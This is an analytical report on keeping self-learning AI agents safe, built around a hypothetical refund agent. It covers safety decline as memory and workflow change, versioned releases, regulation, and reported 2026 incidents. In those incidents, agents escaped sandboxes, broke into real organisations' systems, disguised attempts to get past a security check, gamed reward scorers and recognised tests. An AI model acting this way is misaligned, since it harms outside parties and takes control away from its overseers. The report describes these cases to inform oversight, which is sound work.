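Sometimes an agent should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem only after causing harm. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and then reported that no suitable seat was available.

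Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so models may not get better at holding back as they get better at tasks. Training the skill directly seems to help. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 32 billion weights, by adding 0.3 to its reward for each relevant question, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks in each field, with the same kinds of gaps as in training, so it is unclear how well the skill would carry over to a refund desk.

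In the meantime, the shop can leave fewer decisions to the agent. Software can send an employee every refund above a set amount and any case that looks unlike past ones. It can also block a cancellation until the agent has checked that a replacement is in stock, which would prevent the mistake with the flight. Robotics researchers are trying a learned version of this idea. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent decides when to interrupt the first, what correction to make and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over. The second agent also learns while it works, so it can make mistakes too and doesn't count as a hard limit.

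## The case for fixing the agent between reviewed releases

An agent can keep changing within hard limits. The shop knows the maximum its agent can pay out in a day, but it doesn't know how the agent will decide tomorrow's cases, because the agent may learn something tonight. The shop can avoid this by keeping the agent fixed between reviewed releases. The agent still handles real refunds and logs the results, but the logs don't affect its behaviour until people have reviewed them and built and tested a new version.

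The main argument for fixing the agent between reviewed releases is that a test or track record describes only the version of the agent that produced it. The manager promoted the refund agent on late parcels based on a window of 200 cases, which covered two days. If the agent had also been saving 30 notes a day to its memory, those cases would have come from about 60 slightly different versions, and the version the manager promoted would have decided about three of them. The other 197 cases would be good evidence only if small changes in memory cause small changes in behaviour. Two groups of researchers have compared agents before and after they learned, and their results suggest that the shop shouldn't assume this.

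### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Shao and colleagues tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which its software calls the model).

To study changes to the weights, the researchers tested models that had trained themselves on tasks of their own making. In one method, called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The researchers gave the models harmful requests before and after this training, including the 400 in a standard test called HarmBench. Every model gave fewer safe responses afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Safety declined even when the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a person checking the training data would have found nothing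 to remove. Another agent, which operates a computer, avoided phishing websites (fake pages that steal passwords) before it trained on its own past failures, but lost this caution completely afterwards.

The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. A coding agent worked on 50 ordinary programming problems in three rounds and saved the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write malicious software, with those strategies in its context. It refused little more than half of these requests, whereas it had refused almost all of them before the programming work.

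A second memory experiment used 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history showed what an agent had done and what feedback it had received, and was followed by a new request. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassuring people, advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models of 2025 made unsafe choices in most cases when given the histories, and none without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment shows how models react to a misleading memory, but not how often a memory becomes misleading in normal use.

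They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it after every ten conversations with ten requests each time. The results were stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The experiment used a single model and only ten requests per test, so the timing means little. But a shop that tested this agent at round 50 would have been badly wrong to rely on the result at round 60.

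The workflow experiment used an automatic optimiser, which spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's steps to raise its score on programming problems. The winning workflow has the model write three answers and then choose the best. This looks harmless, but when the request is for malicious software, the most complete answer is also the most dangerous one. The results for memory and workflow were as follows:

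| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Requests for malicious software refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Requests for malicious software fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Histories of past cases | Unsafe choices, on average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow of a coding agent | Requests for malicious software refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
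| Workflow of a coding agent | Requests for malicious software fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes in the table were short instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. They recovered only part of the loss. An added round of safety training raised one self-trained model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

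To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive that an attacker could have built to write files where they don't belong. Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. These agents began without any tools, so there is no earlier rate for comparison, and some might have made the same mistake with a newly written tool. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular programs and had agents turn them into tools. The most careful model refused 7% of the programs, and 69% when explicitly told to check for danger first.

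### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Some of these agents had learned from misleading feedback, such as a high rating for an undeserved refund. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory is safe when it contains only good work. The researchers kept the weights of seven models fixed, let the models build memories from harmless tasks alone, and then gave them harmful requests.

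They used two kinds of memory. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a set of past tasks and then stays the same. ReasoningBank keeps growing, because the agent adds lessons from its successes and failures as it works. The harmless tasks were ordinary errands on WebArena's test websites or household jobs in a simulator.

With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more harmful requests than before on all three tests. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the models, the rise was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, 2 to 7 points on a larger set of web tasks, and 3 to 12 points on dangerous household instructions. A six-point rise for one model on 100 tasks could be chance, but chance would not easily explain a rise in all 21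 comparisons.

With ReasoningBank, the share rose early and stayed high. The researchers followed one model for more than 800 steps. Its share rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to the starting level.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the memories, which describe how to get things done but hardly ever when to stop. In one example, they told a household agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved three notes, which advised it to activate key components, to locate objects before moving them, and to break tasks into smaller steps. The advice was sensible, but the agent used it to plan a task that could start a fire. To check whether longer input alone was to blame, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the BrowserART tasks, compared with 51% with the growing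 memory and 37% at the start. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where memory turned a safe result into an unsafe one, depending on the model, the notes mainly helped the agent write its plan in the required format. Those agents had previously failed at the harmful task because of formatting mistakes, so memory made them more competent but not necessarily less cautious.

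As a remedy, the researchers added memories of refusing harmful requests. This largely prevented the rise, but the agents also began to refuse legitimate tasks. The study's charts show a clear drop in completed tasks, but it gives no figures. A refund agent with memories of turning away fraudsters might start turning away honest customers.

A hard limit such as the refund cap holds whatever the agent remembers, as supporters of live learning can point out. But if a customer's former partner writes in to ask where a parcel went, the customer's safety may depend on the agent being suspicious, and that kind of caution declined in both studies.

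The results are also less favourable to fixed agents than they first appear. Agent Workflow Memory was already fixed when the tests began, and its entries came from harmless tasks, so an employee who reviewed them one at a time would probably have approved nearly all of them. Reviewing lessons is therefore not enough. Somebody has to test the complete new version on harmful requests, and the advantage of a fixed agent is that the version they test is the one that customers will meet. (The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold up better.)

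### From the logs to a new version

Suppose the shop is running version 12 of its refund agent. A version should include everything that shapes the agent's behaviour: the model, instructions, memory, skills, tools and workflow. The shop stores these together under one number, because an old memory combined with a new model is an agent that nobody has tested. While version 12 is in service, it can read its memory but not change it. If it finds something worth remembering, it writes a suggestion to a separate file that it can't read.

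Version 12 mishandles parcels at pick-up points, as in the earlier example, and refuses refunds it should grant. An employee reads the logs, the reviewers' corrections and the agent's suggestions. The employee accepts the suggestion that a parcel at a pick-up point has not reached the customer, but rejects the suggestion that customers who get a quick refund give five stars, because it could lead to the same collapse that Shao and colleagues saw at round 60.

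The developer then builds version 13 away from live customers, by adding the note to a copy or training on the corrected cases. Version 13 must pass tests on new pick-up cases, on older cases that version 12 got right, and on harmful requests such as attempts to obtain another customer's address. Shao and colleagues include such safety tests in their checklist for self-evolving agents, along with a log of every change and a tested way to return to a version marked as safe.

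The shop should compare version 13 with a fixed standard as well as with version 12. If it accepts any version whose refusal rate on harmful requests is at most 1 percentage point below its predecessor's, twelve releases could lower that rate from 99% to 87% without failing a test.

If version 13 passes, the shop gives it a small share of the traffic, perhaps 5% of the 800 or so requests the agent decides each day without a person, or 40 a day. The software assigns customers at random and keeps each customer on the same version, so nobody gets different answers to the same complaint. For ten days, staff audit all 400 decisions by version 13 and a random 400 by version 12. If version 12 is wrong 2% of the time and version 13 is wrong 6% of the time, the auditors will find about 8 errors and 24 errors, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The shop then returns everyone to version 12, and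 the trial has caused about 16 extra mistakes. A full release would have caused about 320 in the same ten days.

A smaller decline is harder to detect. If version 13 is wrong 3% of the time, the auditors will find about 12 errors, which could easily be chance. The shop therefore routes 20% of requests to version 13, then 50%, and checks more decisions at each stage before it retires version 12.

Returning to the old version, called a rollback, should take minutes if the shop has kept everything together and practised the switch. But version 12 still gets pick-up parcels wrong, so the shop must require approval for those cases again when it rolls back.

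A release review can still let a bad version through. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some testers had doubts. Before a trial begins, the shop should decide who can stop a release, and let them do so even if they have no measurements to support their objection.

### How the law treats systems that keep learning

Regulators of medical devices have had a similar problem for years. A company with approval for software that finds tumours in scans may later want to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Requiring a new application for each improvement makes patients wait for the better version, but requiring none means that hospitals use a version the regulator hasn't reviewed.

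The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a company describe the changes it plans to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The company can then make the described changes without applying again each time. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports that the agency issued the first final version of this guidance in December 2024. The agency issued the current version in August 2025.

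The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers of such systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. An agent that grants refunds, collects good ratings for them and learns from the ratings would be in roughly this kind of loop.

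The shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent, even though the agent is not a medical device and would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. For example, new facts about couriers could go into the memory after a short test, as long as the error rate stays below 3% and the agent refuses as many harmful requests as before. A new tool or a higher refund limit would need a full review.

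It is less clear how such a plan would work for an agent that writes its own notes, because nobody can list the notes in advance. The provider could instead limit the results, for example by setting a maximum error rate, and show that learning stays within those limits. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that learning from user interactions may be exempt from reassessment if the provider anticipated and assessed its effects. The exemption would apply only within the limits of the original risk assessment. The paper also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A provider with a very broad plan could avoid most later checks, and CERRE wants official guidance on which updates count as routine.

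These duties do not apply yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies among its reasons.

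According to Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when an update would make them safer.

### What a fixed agent costs

The strongest objection to keeping an agent fixed between releases is that it goes on making known mistakes. The shop may understand the pick-up problem within two days and still have to wait three weeks for the next release. If it requires approval for all late-parcel refunds for those 20 or so days, it loses the $320 a day that the promotion had saved, or about $6,400. An agent that learned from corrections could have stopped making the mistake the same afternoon.

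The shop can reduce this cost without changing the agent. Software outside the agent could send every parcel at a pick-up point to an employee and leave the other late parcels to version 12. If this affects 20 parcels a day, the extra reviews cost $80 a day, or $1,600 over the 20 days. This works because the shop can describe the fault precisely. It would be much harder to write a rule for a vaguer fault, such as being too suspicious of customers who write poor English.

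Fixing the agent also lets attackers reuse any weakness they find. If a fraudster discovers that version 12 accepts a certain kind of edited photograph, the trick will work every time until somebody notices it, and the fraudster can share it with others. A learning agent might adapt to the trick sooner, but it could equally learn to keep accepting such photographs because the fraudster gives it five-star ratings.

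The agent's knowledge also goes out of date. Some of it can stay current if the agent looks up facts in sources that employees maintain, such as price lists and courier rules. Updating these sources also changes what the agent does, so a version is never completely fixed. But people decide what goes into these sources, whereas an agent that learns from its own work decides what to learn from each case.

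More frequent releases would help. Cursor's five-hour rounds show that tested releases don't have to be monthly. However, Cursor has far more live use to learn from than the shop does. The shop needs ten days to try a new version on 400 requests, and it spends $3,200 on the 800 audits. If it released a new version every day, it would have to skip most of the trial.

Many agents that people think of as fixed already change between releases. Anthropic's memory and "dreaming" features, for example, can alter an agent's notes without a person reviewing the result. An operator who tests an agent and then leaves such features on has tested only the agent's starting point. Switching memory off would be unpopular, since customers don't want to explain the same complaint twice. The shop could instead give each customer a memory that the agent can't read when talking to anyone else. Then a bad lesson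 can't spread to other customers, although a patient customer might still persuade the agent over several chats that they are always owed a refund. To prevent this, the memory should hold only facts, such as order numbers and earlier complaints, and no lessons about how to decide.

The model can also change without the shop doing anything. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The shop should ask its vendor to keep the model version fixed, or at least to announce replacements in time for a trial.

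### When a change should bring back closer oversight

The shop could treat every new version as an agent with no track record. Under the promotion rules described earlier, each release would then begin with at least eight days of full approval for late parcels, because promotion requires four windows of two days each. If the shop instead ignored changes, it would be relying on the record of an agent it no longer uses.

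Comparing what the two versions do is a better guide than the size of the edit, because a single refund was enough to change the agent that Shao and colleagues followed. Suppose versions 12 and 13 both handle the same 1,000 past requests in a sandbox and decide differently on 10 of them. Even if version 13 is wrong on all 10, its error rate on the 1,000 requests is at most 1 percentage point higher than version 12's. An employee can also read the 10 cases. If version 13 is right on 7 and version 12 on 3, the new version is slightly better, and most of what the shop knew about common mistakes still applies.

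This comparison covers only the kinds of request in the sample, so it should come with the safety tests and a small trial. How much oversight to restore also depends on which part has changed. CERRE distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system, to the safeguards, and to the organisation that oversees them. For the shop, these might lead to the following rules:

| Change | What the shop does |
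|---|---|
| New model or retrained weights | Puts every task back under approval until the comparison and safety tests are done, then starts a small trial |
| New tool or wider permission | Requires approval each time the agent uses it, and reruns the safety tests |
| New note or skill that all conversations share | Reruns the safety tests for the whole agent, then starts a small trial |
| Looser filter or other safeguard | Puts the tasks that relied on it back under approval |
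| New auditors or audit rules | Has the new auditors recheck a sample of old decisions before comparing error rates |

A shared note gets the full set of safety tests because notes about ordinary tasks made agents less cautious about unrelated, harmful tasks. The shop would miss this effect if it tested only the late-parcel cases the note covers.

A change in another system can also make an agent's record out of date. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first system's maker improves it under an approved change plan, the alarm system may work less well, even though it hasn't changed, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Similarly, if the refund agent uses a fraud score from an outside company, the shop should require approval again for the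 affected refunds when that company updates its score, even if version 12 of the agent hasn't changed.

Comparing versions gives almost no reassurance about severe failures. The shop's margin for actions that could expose payment data was about four failures in a million. If version 13 behaves differently in one of every 250,000 cases, those differences could use up the whole margin, and a replay of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss them. The shop should therefore keep these actions behind hard limits or human approval in every version.

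## Does a sandbox hold, and do its results carry over?

The refund agent practises in a sandbox, where the shop also tests each new version before release. The shop assumes that nothing the agent does in the sandbox affects anyone outside it, and that an agent that behaves well there will behave well with customers. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A sealed sandbox may give misleading results, and an agent may escape a sandbox that would have predicted its live behaviour quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic ran into both problems in 2026 and described them publicly.

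### Three failures of containment

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had checked the sandbox beforehand and ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what they were capable of. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks exploited previously unknown software flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

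OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that discovery was. They repaired the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had got out again. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case from earlier in the year, which OpenAI did not disclose for weeks.

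After July, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes as it works. The company already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

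OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into fictional companies, and they were told that they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

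The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of these records at random would probably have found none of the six. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began. It later added software that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

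OpenAI's next failure came on 20 September, about a month after it announced its stronger controls. An agent in training was supposed to identify a person from biographical clues without internet access, but it found a configuration gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff halted it by hand, roughly two and a half hours after the alert. The Israeli news site ynet reports confusion over whether to stop the run at all. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff overran it by about two hours.

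OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. It added two separate barriers, either of which it says would have prevented the connection, and abandoned training the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements had been insufficient. This is a little harsh on detection, because OpenAI noticed the September escape within minutes, whereas in July it had taken more than a week. Stopping the agent was what failed. The shop could avoid this by having its software halt the agent on any serious alert unless a person overrides it, and by testing the halt every month with a false alarm.

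Detection is also much slower when nobody is watching in real time. The false police tip described earlier went out on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### Repairable mistakes or a lasting contest

Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mainly on the test set-up. Its models had used an open connection, and their instructions had led them to treat everything they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from tests built by the same partner. If that partner's configuration mistakes account for all four, checking connections before each test should prevent most repeats. OpenAI's September incident also began with a configuration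 mistake, which the company has fixed.

The July incident is harder to explain this way, because the agents found unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had already tested. The difficulty of the tasks seems to have played a large part. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which may explain some of this difference. OpenAI also says that the agents behind the incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

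More capable agents also search harder for ways out. In a separate case, an OpenAI model trained for long tasks took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, while earlier models had given up. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that when a model finds several surprising ways out, developers should expect smarter models to find many more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the July events a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times quotes him as warning that similar events could easily occur in financial markets.

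OpenAI's tests of its own defences support this view. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack the services that still had outside connections, and they found flaws in almost every one. OpenAI patched the flaws and says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This is reassuring about easy routes, but harder ones may remain.

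In a pilot review, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

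By 31 August, Anthropic had also revised its explanation, attributing its incidents to two problems in the models themselves as well as to operational failures. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of a real target in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to solve a test.

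Anthropic traces such behaviour partly to training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. The model then tried to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. How hard an agent tries to escape its sandbox therefore depends on what its training rewarded as well as on its capabilities.

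Developers can repair most of the individual flaws, but those with the most capable models seem likely to have to keep finding and repairing new ones, because each repair closes one way out and leaves an unknown number of others. They have some advantages, since they can use their own agents to find flaws first and they choose the tasks. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and stopping.

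A refund agent has less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, but ordinary office tasks have also caused trouble. An unreleased Claude model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. The shop should give every practice case an acceptable outcome, even if that is only passing the case to an employee. It should also set up the agent so that the exercise ends if the practice copy fails.

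### What limited use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) also describes a model that did things the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed. The model can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The unexpected behavior appeared when OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

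In one case, the model was working on a public contest for training small language models efficiently. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked for them on a public site. The model followed the contest's rules and got past the sandbox to post there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing so to get around the check. A reviewer looking at one step at a time might have accepted each of them.

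OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

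This is a good example of the staged release that OpenAI recommends, since a few monitored users encountered the problems before many unmonitored ones could. The replay is weaker evidence, because it used situations that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing the second time. The missed actions included a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if the command hadn't timed out. OpenAI classed this as low severity, but the outcome seems to have depended partly on luck.

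### Why sandbox results can mislead

The tests that missed these failures were suited to models that work for shorter periods. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions at each step. It has about a 2% chance of doing so at least once in a 20-step test, but an 86% chance in a 2,000-step job. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the chance per step may also rise as the work goes on. At the refund desk, a simulated customer might make one complaint and accept the answer, while a real customer may keep writing for three weeks, confuse two orders and forward an old reply. By then the agent may have lost track of the rule about payment data.

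The software around the model also affects test results. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same cyber tasks. This tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Testing the model without them could therefore greatly overstate the risk from the finished product. A test can also understate the risk, for example if the shop's sandbox has a filter that someone forgot to switch on in the live system.

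A sandbox can also lack the rare conditions that cause a failure. Suppose the refund agent exposes a payment record only when two customers have the same name. A shared name comes up in one of every 5,000 live conversations, and the agent makes the mistake in half of those, so it leaks a record in one of every 10,000. If the designer gave every invented customer a different name, the agent could complete 50,000 simulated conversations without a leak. By the usual statistical rule, the shop could then be 95% confident that the leak rate is below one in 16,000, but only for conversations like the simulated ones. The live rate would still be one in 10,000.

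Real triggers can be just as hard to foresee. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In November, OpenAI disclosed that, after a context reset, one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions from outsiders. Even a sandbox designer who simulated a context reset would have had to guess that email needed monitoring.

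Flaws in the scoring cause a different kind of error, in which the agent learns to exploit the sandbox and its scores rise without any improvement in its work. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding more and more disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks. Its automated checks had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

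This can cause harm even when the agent is wrong about the scoring. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. But they had read in a public description of the test that the answer alone was not enough, and many continued their attack for days to satisfy the extra condition. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that condition, so the additional attacks didn't raise their scores.

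The shop can look for scoring errors by having an employee read the best-scoring conversations as well as the worst. If the agent's score on damaged items rises from 85% to 99% in one night, it has probably learned to exploit an error in the scorer. A second scorer that the agent never trains against would help confirm this.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with customers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. During the run, the rate at which the model showed that it recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually detect recognition from a model's written reasoning, so they may miss cases where the model doesn't mention it.

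The effect on a test result depends on how the model acts once it has recognised the test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, fails in a fraction *g* of those, and fails in a fraction *f* of the rest, the measured failure rate is

*a* · *g* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it believes the customer is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the shop measures a failure rate of about 4%, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises 90%, the shop measures 0.5%. Even at 20.6%, the measured rate could be far too low, because the tests the agent recognises may be the ones that offer an obvious temptation, where it would otherwise have failed.

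The evidence from 2026 is of a different kind. It includes the opposite mistake, where a model takes the real world for a test. In five of Anthropic's six runs, the model eventually concluded that its target was real, but it stopped in only one. The four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 continued anyway, two of them because the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. The model that stopped in another run was Anthropic's newest, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from six uncontrolled cases.

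These incidents leave sandbox designers with a choice between two risks. The agent may learn to recognise invented customers, for example by their tidy names and consecutive order numbers, and behave well only for them. But if the sandbox is indistinguishable from the live system, an agent that knows it often practises on copies may treat a real customer as another exercise.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the sandbox, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may mislead the model, while "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule. The shop could similarly give its agent the same rules in the sandbox and in deployment, and never tell it that a customer is invented. The agent's good behaviour would then depend less on its guess about where it is, although it could still behave differently when it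 expects a person to review its work.

### What would show that a sandbox predicts live behaviour

The shop could compare failure rates for the same version of the agent on the same kinds of task, inside the sandbox and outside. An overall comparison isn't enough, because the two settings may contain different mixtures of cases. Suppose the shop finds the following (with auditors checking the live decisions):

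| Kind of case | Share of sandbox cases | Share of live cases | Error rate in sandbox | Error rate live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 80% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Damaged item | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7% |
| Disputed delivery | 10% | 20% | 8% | 15% |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

The live error rate is 3.2 percentage points higher. The shop can correct for the different mixtures by weighting each sandbox error rate by the live share of that kind of case:

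0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.1%

Of the gap, 1.2 points come from too many easy cases in the sandbox. The shop could have predicted that part before release by counting the cases of each kind in its records. The other 2 points come from the agent doing worse with real customers on the same kind of case, which the shop can discover only by auditing live decisions. In this example, sandbox results predict the agent's performance well on late parcels but badly on disputed deliveries, so the shop could rely on them for late parcels and keep employees checking disputed deliveries.

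Rebuilding individual live cases in the sandbox would be a stricter test. If the agent made 20 mistakes on 400 audited requests, the shop can see whether it makes the same 20 on the copies. The sandbox and live use can have equal error rates but different mistakes, and then a fix that works in the sandbox may do nothing for customers. The shop should also repeat the comparison over several releases and write down its prediction before each one. A sandbox that always understates the error rate is still useful for choosing between versions if it ranks them in the same order as live use does.

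None of this works well for severe failures. The shop hopes to see no leaks in live use, which would leave it no live rate to compare with the sandbox's. It can still compare the less serious events that tend to come before a leak, such as attempts to open a payment record that the agent doesn't need. A hard limit can block and count these attempts in both settings.

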